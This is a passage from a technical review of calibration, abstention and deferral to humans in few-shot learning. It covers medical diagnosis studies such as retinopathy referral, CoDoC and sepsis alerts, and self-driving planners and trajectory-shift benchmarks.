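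The number of tasks can also give a false impression of how varied a benchmark is. The 15,504 test tasks on mini-ImageNet use only 20 classes, and each class appears in 3,876 of them. A single class that the model confuses with others would affect a quarter of the results.

Accuracy also depends on how researchers divide the data between training and testing. Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters that Pandey and Yu rotated, contains 50 alphabets. Many researchers divide the characters at random, so a model can train on some letters of an alphabet and be tested on others. On tasks with 20 characters and one example of each, MAML's published accuracy with a random division was 95.8%. When Nguyen and colleagues ran it with separate alphabets for training and testing, its accuracy was 84.4%. They did not measure calibration on these tasks, but a model whose confidence stayed at about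 96% would have been overconfident by more than 11 percentage points on what most people would consider the same problem.

The labels in these image benchmarks always refer to the kind of object or character in the picture. Five labelled photographs might also differ in background or main colour, but the test labels are never based on those differences. A model can therefore score well by always classifying by object or character, and good calibration on these benchmarks doesn't show that it could recognise a different task. The ambiguous face-classification tasks that Finn and colleagues used come closer to testing this ability.

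## Clinical evidence: retrospective tests, deferral studies and systems in use

A hospital that installs a diagnostic model usually has far fewer labelled cases than the model's developers had. A different scanner changes the images, and a different group of patients changes how common each condition is. A rare disease is an entirely new task, because the model must learn a new label from a handful of cases.

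The labelling rule can also differ between clinics without anybody noticing. Clinics grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and international guidelines recommend referring patients to an eye specialist from grade 2. Suppose a more cautious clinic refers them from grade 1. If its ten labelled photographs all have grades 0, 3 or 4, they fit both rules. A model that has learned the usual rule may then confidently clear every patient with grade 1, even though this clinic would refer them.

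Most clinical studies keep the task fixed, change the images or the patients, and check whether the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. They therefore test confidence in general rather than uncertainty about which task the model faces. The results are still relevant to few-shot models, which face the same changes with less data to correct for them.

### Retinal photographs from another country

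In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained models to recognise diabetic retinopathy of grade 2 or worse, using 35,126 retinal photographs from EyePACS, a US collection. They tested the models on 42,670 more EyePACS photographs and on 2,929 from India, which came from different patients and equipment and contained more noise. At each *referral rate*, the models passed their most uncertain cases to an imaginary specialist, and the researchers scored the models on the rest.

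These are the results for four of the twelve methods, with no referral and with 70% of cases referred:

| | US accuracy, none referred | US accuracy, 70% referred | India accuracy, none referred | India accuracy, 70% referred | India AUC, none referred | India AUC, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 0.922 | 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 0.940 | 0.653 |
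| Ensemble of networks | 90.3% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 0.942 | 0.674 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8% | 96.7% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 0.932 | 0.942 |

*Monte Carlo dropout* switches off random parts of a network and averages the predictions from several runs. A *mean-field* network learns a separate normal distribution for each weight. The AUC here is the chance that a diseased eye gets a higher score than a healthy one.

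Referral worked well on the American photographs. On the Indian ones, the single network referred the 70% it was least certain about and got about 128 of the remaining 879 wrong. Referring cases at random would have left about 121 errors, so the network's uncertainty did not help it choose which cases to refer. Its AUC on the remaining photographs was 0.554, meaning its scores hardly distinguished diseased eyes from healthy ones.

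Band and colleagues conclude that most methods did no better than random referral after the change of country. The AUC results are consistent with this, but some methods did beat random referral on accuracy. The ordinary ensemble left about 87 errors where random referral would have left about 110, and the mean-field ensemble left about 53 rather than 114.

A hospital could not have predicted these results from the usual tests. Before referral, every method had a higher AUC in India than in the United States. Nearly all of them met the British National Health Service's minimum of 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients a test flags) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) on the Indian data, but only the two versions of Monte Carlo dropout did so on the American data. A hospital choosing by the American results would have picked Monte Carlo dropout over the mean-field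 ensemble, whose uncertainty estimates stayed much more reliable in India.

In a second test, models trained on 33,545 photographs with grades 0 to 2 had to classify 3,524 photographs of more severe disease, grades 3 and 4. This comes closer to task ambiguity, because the training photographs fit both "grade 2 only" and "grade 2 or worse", and only the more severe cases separate the two rules. Band and colleagues expected good models to classify the severe cases correctly but with more uncertainty, since severe disease has some signs of its own, such as bleeding inside the eye. They did not present the test as a case of task ambiguity.

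The models generalised better than expected, and accuracy rose steadily with the referral rate. Monte Carlo dropout made no errors once it had referred about half the cases, while the single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. But several methods, including the single mean-field network, missed some of the severe cases and gave them low uncertainty, so no specialist would have seen them. The mean-field network had been one of the best after the change of country, so a method that performs well on images from a new camera may still be confidently wrong about a more advanced stage of the disease.

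### Five labelled images per class

Fayjie, Borah and colleagues (2024) included a real few-shot learner in a smaller comparison, *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning for Lung Carcinoma Classification*. They trained all the methods on 2,322 microscope images of lung tissue, some healthy and some with adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer. The few-shot learner was a *prototypical network*. It takes five labelled images of each class from a new dataset, turns each image into a list of numbers, and averages each class's five lists into a prototype. It then assigns a new image to the class with the nearer prototype.

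The network's confidence depends only on the difference between the two distances. If an image is 1 unit from one prototype and 3 from the other, the network assigns the nearer class an 88% probability. It does the same for an image at distances of 21 and 23, although that image resembles neither class. The method therefore has no built-in way to flag an unfamiliar image.

In their main results, Fayjie and colleagues measured average entropy but not calibration error. The average entropy still limits the possible range of average confidence. With two classes and an average entropy of h bits, the average confidence is at least 1 − h/2 and at most the confidence whose entropy is h bits. The calculation below assumes that their entropy figures are in bits, because some would otherwise be too high for two classes.

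| New data | Images in dataset | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, few-shot | Average confidence, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma from other hospitals | 156 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 98.4% to 99.7% |
| Another type of lung cancer | 341 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 84.6% to 94.5% |
| Colon adenocarcinoma | 377 | 75.8% | 75.9% | 75.1% to 89.1% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 624 | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% to 86.3% |

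The few-shot learner was overconfident by at least 4.6 points on the same cancer from other hospitals and by at least 6.8 points on the X-rays, and slightly underconfident on the other type of lung cancer. Its average uncertainty was much higher on the two datasets where it did worst, which was some warning of poor performance. But its overall uncertainty was lowest on the same cancer from other hospitals, where it was clearly overconfident.

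The few-shot learner's narrow lead in accuracy is unimpressive because it received ten labelled images from each new dataset, while the other methods received none. Even with those images, its accuracy on X-rays is hardly better than the 62.5% it would get by answering "pneumonia" every time. Fayjie and colleagues also averaged over only 20 test tasks. A further dataset, on subtypes of adenocarcinoma, had only 46 slides, so an accuracy near 59% has a standard error of about 7 points.

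This study gives a model a new task with few labels, as a clinic would, but it does not test whether the model can identify its task, because the ten images show only one plausible distinction, healthy or diseased.

### Newer methods for medical images

*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* confirmed, with 16 labelled images per class, that tuning and calibrating on the same images makes conformal sets unreliable, while refitting for each candidate label kept average coverage close to the target. The paper also points out that few-shot methods usually assume equal numbers of examples from each class. Nobody knows in advance how common each diagnosis will be among a clinic's patients, and better tuning cannot remove that difficulty.

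Suppose a clinic calibrates on equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and gets 90% coverage, averaged from 99% for malignant lesions and 81% for benign ones. If only 5% of its patients have a malignant lesion, coverage is 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 81%, or about 82%. The clinic would see nearly twice the error rate it had planned for, without any change in the scanner or the rule.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) studies large pretrained models that process whole microscope slides. In one experiment, models were trained on one of the two CAMELYON collections of lymph-node slides and tested on the other. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction still separated right answers from wrong ones, but uncertainty from a single model was not always enough to do so. The single-model result agrees with the retinal study. In that study,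 however, the ordinary ensemble kept only a small part of its benefit after the shift, so using an ensemble does not guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates on data from a new source.

### Language models that may decline

The easiest way to let a medical language model abstain is to offer it that option. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) does this in MedAbstain, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions. Some versions of a question leave out a crucial part of the context, some add an option to abstain, and the paper uses conformal prediction to measure how uncertain the model is about its choice. For some of the larger or commercial models, including GPT-4.1, adding the option to abstain did not always raise uncertainty.

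MedAbstain tests whether models detect ambiguous inputs. Leaving out a crucial test result makes a question unanswerable, but the task is still clearly to pick the correct option. A model could therefore do well on MedAbstain and still infer the wrong task from a doctor's three worked examples of how to file a referral letter.

In an interview for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn’t know." However, in discussing Quicker, a system that drafts treatment recommendations from published research, *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* warns that a system that abstains too readily could withhold well-supported advice and delay care.

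The same commentary proposes giving two figures with each recommendation: how certain the medical evidence is, and how confident the model is that it has read the evidence correctly. Only low confidence in the model's reading should trigger a referral. If trials of a drug disagree, a model can report that accurately, and a doctor who read the same trials would be no more certain. Because language models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated, the commentary recommends that developers check it, for instance against the decisions of guideline panels.

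### CoDoC: learning when to defer

The studies so far score a model on the cases it keeps and assume that a specialist will handle the rest correctly. But specialists also make mistakes, and some of the cases that are hard for a model are hard for them too. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) presented CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), a system that uses the clinicians' own record to learn when deferral helps.

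CoDoC needs only the score that an existing diagnostic model gives each case, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without access to the product's workings. It has four steps:

1. Collect tuning cases with the model's score, the clinicians' decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test.
2. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity. Specificity gets the weight 1 − λ.
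3. Estimate how common each score is among diseased and healthy patients whom the clinicians flagged, and among those they cleared. Smooth the estimates so that a few unusual cases do not decide the result.
4. For each score, calculate whether deferring would raise the weighted total of sensitivity and specificity, and defer if it would.

If a score z is below the model's cut-off, the model's own answer is "healthy". Deferring then changes the outcome only when the clinician would flag the patient, which is good if the patient is diseased and bad otherwise. The advantage of deferring is

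A(z) = λ · f(z, flagged | diseased) − (1 − λ) · f(z, flagged | healthy)

where f is the smoothed frequency from step 3. Above the cut-off, the same reasoning applies to patients whom the clinician would clear. Suppose that 2% of all diseased patients and 3% of all healthy ones have scores in a certain range and would be flagged by a clinician. With λ at 0.5 the advantage is −0.5 points, so CoDoC keeps the model's answer. With λ at 0.7 it is +0.5 points, and CoDoC defers.

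Unlike Chow's rule, CoDoC does not need calibrated scores. If the model is often wrong at a score of 0.97 and clinicians do better on those cases, the tuning data will show it.

### Mammograms and chest X-rays

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In English screening, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The two American tests compare CoDoC with a single reader.

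| | CoDoC, sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, set for specificity | 68.3% / 96.9% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
| England, set for sensitivity | 71.0% / 95.1% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
| US, model unfamiliar with the site, set for specificity | 50.0% / 91.2% | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% |
| US, model unfamiliar with the site, set for sensitivity | 56.9% / 87.5% | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% |
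| US, second model on data from its own site | 96.7% / 90.9% | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% |

In the first English setting, CoDoC would have spared about 200 women a false alarm and cut the average number of readings per mammogram from 2.1 to 0.7. The journal version, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023), reports a 25% fall in false positives, but the rates in the preprint imply about 20%.

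The second English setting found about 14 more cancers than double reading did and produced about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the specificity as non-inferior, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points. In this group, a loss of 5 points would mean nearly 1,300 extra false alarms, which few screening programmes would regard as negligible.

The result in the last row looks the most impressive but is based on the fewest cancers. The dataset contained 61 examinations with a malignant lesion, split evenly between tuning and testing, so the sensitivity of 96.7% probably corresponds to 29 cancers out of 30. That result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 83%.

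For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, half for tuning and half for testing. Five commercial models and a group of radiologists judged who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 points for three of the models without a significant loss of sensitivity. It had no significant benefit for the other two models, which were the most accurate.

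To find out why, they let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and even learn from the test cases themselves. The two best models still gained almost nothing. No rule based on their scores could have done much better, because the scores did not show where the radiologists would be right and the model wrong. A hospital can run this check before paying anyone to read deferred cases.

### Moving CoDoC to a new site

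The American site in the table's third and fourth rows comes closest to the clinic with few labels. The diagnostic model had never trained on patients from this site and was less accurate there. CoDoC then learned from 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, and was tested on 8,981 cases, including 174 cancers. The gain in sensitivity was 6.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2), which amounts to 12 cancers.

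Few hospitals have thousands of cases with a known outcome, but Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC also outperformed both the model and the clinicians after tuning on only 40 cases from the new site. The choice of cases must matter a great deal in such a small sample. Cancers made up 1.6% of the local tuning data, so 40 cases drawn at random would include no cancers 53% of the time. CoDoC could not learn from such a sample when clinicians catch cancers that the model misses.

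CoDoC has the same limitation as CalibFormer. It uses only the model's score, so it cannot distinguish two patients with the same score, even if two candidate tasks give the same prediction for one patient and different predictions for the other. These experiments test confidence and complementarity, but they test task uncertainty only to the extent that it affects the score.

All the results come from simulations on past cases. Each simulation combines the model's answers with decisions clinicians had made in ordinary work, and so assumes they would decide the same way if a computer had picked out the difficult cases for them.

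### How people respond to a deferral

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption with wildlife photographs. A model screened pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti for animals and deferred those with uncertain predictions. Each of the 198 participants, recruited online, judged 80 deferred pictures. They received no message about the model for a quarter of the pictures. For the rest, they learned that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both.

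Participants were right on 58.4% of the pictures without a message, and on 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a picture was difficult. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. On pictures the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points lower than with no message. On pictures it got right, they gained 5.1 points.

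Part of the reason is that the model tended to misclassify pictures that people also found difficult. Participants were already right about most of the pictures the model classified correctly, so its answer could not help them much there. They were close to guessing on the rest, and people follow advice more readily when they are unsure. Bondi and colleagues found that seeing a prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 points when participants' confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high.

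The size of the harm depends on the choice of pictures. Bondi and colleagues balanced the set so that the model was right on exactly half of them. If the effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help once the model was right on more than 63% of the deferred cases, since 5.1 × 0.63 is about 8.7 × 0.37. The model was right on 57.7% of all 1,297 pictures that the system deferred in a larger test set, so showing its predictions would still have done slight harm.

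The study tested online volunteers on pictures of the savannah, so its results may not apply to radiologists reading mammograms. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but the other effects differed, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold elsewhere. For CoDoC, the result means that clinicians' past decisions may overstate or understate how well they would do on deferred cases.

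*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes a small randomised trial in which American pharmacists checked 100 mock prescriptions with help from a model and 100 without. One group saw the model's estimate of its certainty and the other did not. Fifteen pharmacists in each group completed the experiment. According to *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, seeing this estimate generally led to faster decisions and protected pharmacists from bad advice to approve the wrong medicine. In the group that did not see it, the model's help slowed pharmacists down, and bad advice made them less accurate.

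The model in this trial always gave advice, so the trial shows the value of displaying uncertainty, not of abstaining. The pharmacists saw advice on every case, most of which a good model gets right, whereas the volunteers in the wildlife study saw only the cases on which the model was least reliable. This difference may explain why the trial seems to conflict with that study, where the model's answer did harm even with a notice of deferral.

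### A retinopathy tool in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied the use of an abstaining system with real patients. They observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used a Google model to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes eight months of regular visits in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai.

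Before clinics used the model, nurses assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could judge the photographs, so there was a real need for the model. An earlier accuracy test had used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable. In the clinics, however, poor lighting produced photographs that the system could not grade. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that this frustrated the nurses. Slow internet connections delayed screening or forced clinics to reschedule appointments. There were also concerns about the time, money and travel that the new process might require of patients.

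Refusing to grade a dark photograph is a sensible form of abstention, because a patient wrongly graded "healthy" could lose their sight. But the resulting referral can also be a burden. With the penalties used earlier, 20 for an error and 1 for a referral, Chow's rule refers every case below 95% confidence. If a referral means a day's travel and lost wages, and its penalty is raised to 4, the threshold falls to 80%. A threshold chosen in a city hospital with a specialist on site can therefore be too strict for a rural clinic, even if the model's confidence is equally accurate in both.

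The referral curves from the retinal benchmark omit all this. They include referred cases as handled, although a patient who never makes the second journey has not received a diagnosis. The refusals in the Thai study were also due to poor image quality, not uncertainty about the task, so the study is evidence about the burden of abstaining, whatever the reason.

### Sepsis alerts and local data

Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tests outside the company found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, so a hospital would have learned little from the average about how well the model worked for its own patients.

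Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that each hospital's copy trains on local data, which in effect treats each hospital as a separate task with plenty of examples. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement on the earlier range, though the hospitals and methods differed. Accuracy still varied considerably between institutions, and staff faced many false alarms.

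False alarms are hard to avoid when a condition is uncommon. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 15% of the others. In a hospital where 5% of patients develop sepsis, 22% of its alerts are right, but where only 2% do, 10% are right. The probability that an alert is right can therefore differ between hospitals even if the model ranks patients equally well in both, which is why the validation study advises hospitals to test the model locally and find ways to silence some alerts.

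A model that calculates a new score every hour has many chances to raise a false alarm for the same patient, so its error rate per prediction can be far lower than its error rate per patient.

Sepsis also shows how a medical task can be ambiguous, because doctors have defined it in several ways. The second version of the model learned from labels based on one definition, Sepsis-3. A hospital that uses a different definition will see errors on patients who meet only one of the two, and the model's confidence cannot indicate these errors because the training labels reflected only Sepsis-3. The large validation measured discrimination and alerts under the chosen definition, but not the model's uncertainty about which definition applied.

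### Patients who get fewer answers

Abstention can raise average accuracy and still leave some patients worse off compared with others. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that the gap between groups can widen as a model abstains more. The cause is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on 900 patients from a large group and 60% accurate on 100 from a small one, and abstains on the less confident half of each group:

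| | Accuracy on all patients | Accuracy on answered patients |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 90% | 98% |
| Small group | 60% | 56% |
| Everyone | 87% | 94% |

Abstention appears to work when judged only by the average, which improves by seven points, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 42. This happens if the model's mistakes on the small group are among its most confident answers, because abstaining then removes mainly correct answers from that group.

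*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), which summarises these experiments, links the effect to misleading correlations in the training data. Such correlations create the same task ambiguity as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. If most of the malignant lesions in the training photographs have a ruler beside them, patients with a malignant lesion and no ruler make up the small group. A model that has learned to find rulers may classify their lesions as benign with high confidence. These experiments are the most direct evidence in this section of what happens when a model has learned the wrong task.

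One remedy is to make the model equally accurate on all groups before it abstains. Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well on such models, which they trained with *group distributionally robust optimization*, a method that aims to reduce error on whichever group has the highest error. The method requires each training patient's group to be recorded. A clinic with ten labelled photographs can hardly measure accuracy by group, and may not know which groups matter.

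Another reply is that a deferred patient still gets a diagnosis from a person. If clinicians are equally good with both groups, deferring more of the small group's cases would narrow the gap in final results. CoDoC offers some support for this. In the English data, it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the diagnostic model did worse than the human reader, even though age was not one of its inputs. It recovered much of the model's lost specificity in that group but could not outperform the reader.

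That reply fails for confident errors, which never reach a clinician. It also relies on deferral being equally burdensome for every group. If older or rural patients wait longer for a specialist, frequent deferral can give them more accurate diagnoses but later treatment. Jones and colleagues leave the burden of abstaining, and the fairness of answering some groups more often than others, to later work.

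### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate each system is and how they measured its accuracy. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override its answers. The Act does not prescribe a measure of calibration or require a confidence figure with every answer, so a system that never abstains could satisfy these provisions.

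The US Food and Drug Administration and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. Under these non-binding principles, developers should consider how well people and the model perform together, tell users about known limitations, and monitor models in use. To assess joint performance, a developer would have to test deferral with clinicians who know that a case has been deferred, as the wildlife study did with volunteers.

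## Driving evidence: simulations and incident investigations

A hospital can set a difficult scan aside until a specialist is free, but driving software has to act while the situation is still ambiguous, because a car travelling at 45 miles per hour covers 20 metres every second.

### What a car may be unsure of

A self-driving car may lack the local rules in an unfamiliar place. Suppose it was trained in a town that allows right turns at red lights and now drives in one that forbids them. Ten examples of turns at green lights would fit both rules, so they wouldn't show which one applies.

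A car can also misjudge its own grip. If v is its speed, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, its shortest stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

At 45 mph, the braking distance is 29 metres if the friction coefficient μ is 0.7, as on a good dry road, and 69 metres if μ is 0.3, as on packed snow. Gentle braking produces almost the same response on both surfaces, so a dozen gentle stops hardly help to distinguish them, but one hard stop would. The vehicle's load is easier to infer, because a heavier vehicle gains speed more slowly for the same engine force, and this shows up often in ordinary driving.

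Other road users are a third source of uncertainty. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, point out that a self-driving car cannot know where other drivers are going, or even which way they will turn at a T-junction if they do not signal. They class this uncertainty as aleatoric, and uncertainty from a car's lack of experience in a new city as epistemic. The boundary between the two depends on how long the car can watch. After watching a driver approach the junction for five seconds, the car cannot predict the turn, but one second later it may see the front wheels turning.

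### What takes the place of abstention

Slowing down is the mildest substitute for abstaining. It gives a car more time to gather evidence, since an object 100 metres ahead is 5 seconds away at 45 mph and 9 seconds away at 25 mph. It also makes a wrong guess less dangerous. Mistaking snow for a dry road adds 39 metres to the stopping distance at 45 mph and 12 metres at 25 mph.

Regulators use the term *minimal risk condition* for a reasonably safe state that a car can reach without a driver, such as a complete stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives Arizona's 2018 definition in its *Highway Accident Report* (2019) on a crash in Tempe. The definition applies after "a failure of the vehicle's automated driving system". It is open to interpretation whether a system has failed when all its parts work but it cannot identify what is in front of it.

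A stationary car can also be a hazard. *Vehicle Automation Report* (Becic, 2019), written for the same investigation, lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Becic does not say how many of these followed unexpected braking, but a car that braked whenever it was uncertain would presumably be hit from behind more often.

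Malinin and colleagues suggest a third possibility, in which the car requests help from a remote operator. If the operator takes ten seconds to answer, a car at 45 mph will have travelled about 200 metres by then. Remote help therefore suits a car that has already stopped, for instance behind a lorry that may be parked or waiting to move.

The car can also hand control to a person inside it, but this takes time too. In the Tempe investigation, Becic found that the operator took control three seconds after an alert, about 19 minutes before the crash. At 45 mph, the car would cover 60 metres in three seconds. Her second takeover came 0.18 seconds after an alert, too fast to be a response to it. She had looked up about a second before the impact and probably reacted to what she saw. These two measurements come from one person, so they cannot establish a typical takeover time, but they show why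 the same alert can be adequate when a car is leaving its mapped area and useless in an emergency.

### Planning for the most pessimistic model

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built two of these substitutes, caution and a request for help, into a planner. Their method, *robust imitative planning*, works as follows:

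1. Collect demonstrations of good driving. In the simulated tests, these came from the simulator's own rule-based autopilot.
2. Train several neural networks on random resamples of the demonstrations. Given a scene, each network assigns a probability to any path the car might take, according to how likely the expert would be to drive it.
3. Score a possible path under each network by the logarithm of that probability, plus a term that rewards ending near the destination.
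4. Give the path the lowest of its scores, and adjust the path until this lowest score is as high as possible.

The fourth step makes the planner pessimistic. A path is acceptable only if no network considers it very unlike the expert's driving. A second version averages the scores instead. Suppose three networks score two ways of reaching an exit from a roundabout:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
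|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across the middle | −1 | −1 | −7 | −3 | −7 |
| Drive round | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The averaging version cuts across, because two networks strongly favour it. The pessimistic version drives round.

Filos and colleagues trained the planners in one simulated town and tested them on road shapes it did not contain. They compared both versions with a single network and with an optimistic version that gives each path its highest score. The table shows the share of trips on which the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation:

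| | Unfamiliar turns (70 trips) | Hills (40 trips) | Roundabouts (50 trips) | Busy town (110 trips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Optimistic | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Average | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Pessimistic | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

The optimistic version is the most useful comparison because it also has several networks and differs only in how it combines their scores. On roundabouts it completed 3 of 50 trips, while the pessimistic version completed 21. Having several networks did not help there unless the planner accounted for their disagreement. Averaging and pessimism performed similarly.

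The gains on unfamiliar turns are within the margins of error, and even the best planner failed on more than half of the roundabout trips. In the busy town, a rival method that read other cars' positions directly from the simulator did slightly better than either version, at 65.5% against 64.5% for averaging. The results are less favourable for infractions per kilometre than for completed trips, since the averaging planner committed more infractions than the single network on the unfamiliar turns, though the margins were wide.

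The same disagreement can trigger a request for help. Filos and colleagues measure it as the variance of the networks' scores for the planner's chosen path. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and checked the method's uncertainty four seconds before the crash. They took that interval from studies of drivers' reaction times. The variance was a useful warning, but the single network's score for its path was not.

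In the roundabout example, the variance is 8 for cutting across and 0 for driving round. The pessimistic planner picks driving round, so it would not request help, even though the networks' scores for cutting across differ widely. The variance would also be 0 if all three networks gave the chosen path a score of −20, predicting that the expert would almost never drive that way. A planner could catch this case by also requesting help when the lowest score is very low.

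When the variance exceeds a limit, the adaptive version of the planner, AdaRIP, requests a demonstration from an expert driver, records it, and updates the networks on it. The update can use any few-shot method. On the tasks where the ordinary planner did worst, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues warn that the updated networks may lose the ability to handle familiar roads and may need many demonstrations, so their experiment shows that adaptation is possible without establishing that a few examples are enough.

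The expert in this experiment was again the simulator's autopilot, which takes over instantly, is never distracted, and drives by the same rules in every test. The roundabouts and hills changed the inputs but not the task, so the tests do not show whether the networks would disagree about an unfamiliar rule. Networks that all learned from one autopilot in one town may well reproduce its driving patterns and give the same wrong answer.

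### Predicting other drivers in a new city

Filos and colleagues also tested their planners on recordings of real traffic in Boston and Singapore, where pessimism and averaging both reduced the prediction error. They could not choose which recordings went into the training set, so this was not a controlled test of a shift.

The vehicle part of *Shifts* contains 600,000 ten-second scenes that Yandex, a Russian technology company, recorded with its self-driving cars in six places. A model receives the first five seconds of each scene and predicts where the other vehicles will go in the next five. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted test scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some of them in rain or snow.

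Malinin and colleagues tested two kinds of network, each alone and in groups of up to five. All of them predicted less accurately after the shift. For a group of five of the simpler networks, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, weighted by the model's confidence in each prediction, rose by 26%. A larger error is tolerable if the model's uncertainty rises with it, but uncertainty barely helped identify the new cities. The AUC for ranking the shifted scenes as more uncertain was between 0.51 and 0.53, depending on the network and group size, where 0.5 is chance.

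The same uncertainty estimates were much better at identifying bad predictions. Malinin and colleagues replaced predictions across all the test scenes with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain, and recorded the average error as they went. The area under the resulting curve is smaller when the error falls faster. For the group of five simpler networks, replacing predictions in random order would give an area of about 32.6 on the main error measure, which is half the error with no replacements. Ordering them by uncertainty gave 10.6.

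The two results are compatible because a good measure of difficulty need not reveal the city. A busy junction in Moscow can be much harder to predict than an empty road in Ann Arbor. Malinin and colleagues suggest that high aleatoric uncertainty in all the scenes may explain the poor detection. The averages imply that only about a fifth of the test scenes came from the new cities, so the good ranking mostly reflects performance in Moscow. A car that slows down when its predictions are uncertain could benefit from this measure wherever the measure still ranks errors well. The measure would not help with a rule that differs between cities, because the car might assign low uncertainty to the wrong behaviour on an empty road.

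### Forecasting the past

Five years later, *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) improved detection on the same data. The method keeps the existing prediction network and adds a small one that predicts the second half of a vehicle's recorded path from the first half. The car has already observed the second half, so it can check this prediction immediately instead of waiting five seconds to check a forecast of the next five. CalibFormer similarly tests a language model on the labelled examples in the model's prompt.

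The size of the prediction error was almost useless as a warning score, with an AUC of 0.51. De Vita and colleagues instead use the length of the error's gradient, which measures how strongly the error would change if the numbers entering the last layer of the added network changed slightly. These numbers are the network's internal description of the scene.

| Score | AUC on *Shifts* |
|---|---|
| Networks tested by Malinin and colleagues | 0.51 to 0.53 |
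| An earlier method that models typical internal descriptions | 0.57 |
| Prediction error on the recent past | 0.51 |
| Gradient at the network's internal description of the scene | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the last layer | 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.71 is a clear improvement but still too low for a dependable alarm. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow normal curves of equal width, an alarm that goes off for 5% of familiar scenes will catch only about 19% of unfamiliar ones. The result also depends heavily on which layer of the network the gradient comes from. De Vita and colleagues present their method as free of tuning, but a developer with no data from the new cities to guide the choice could pick another layer and lose half the advantage over guessing.

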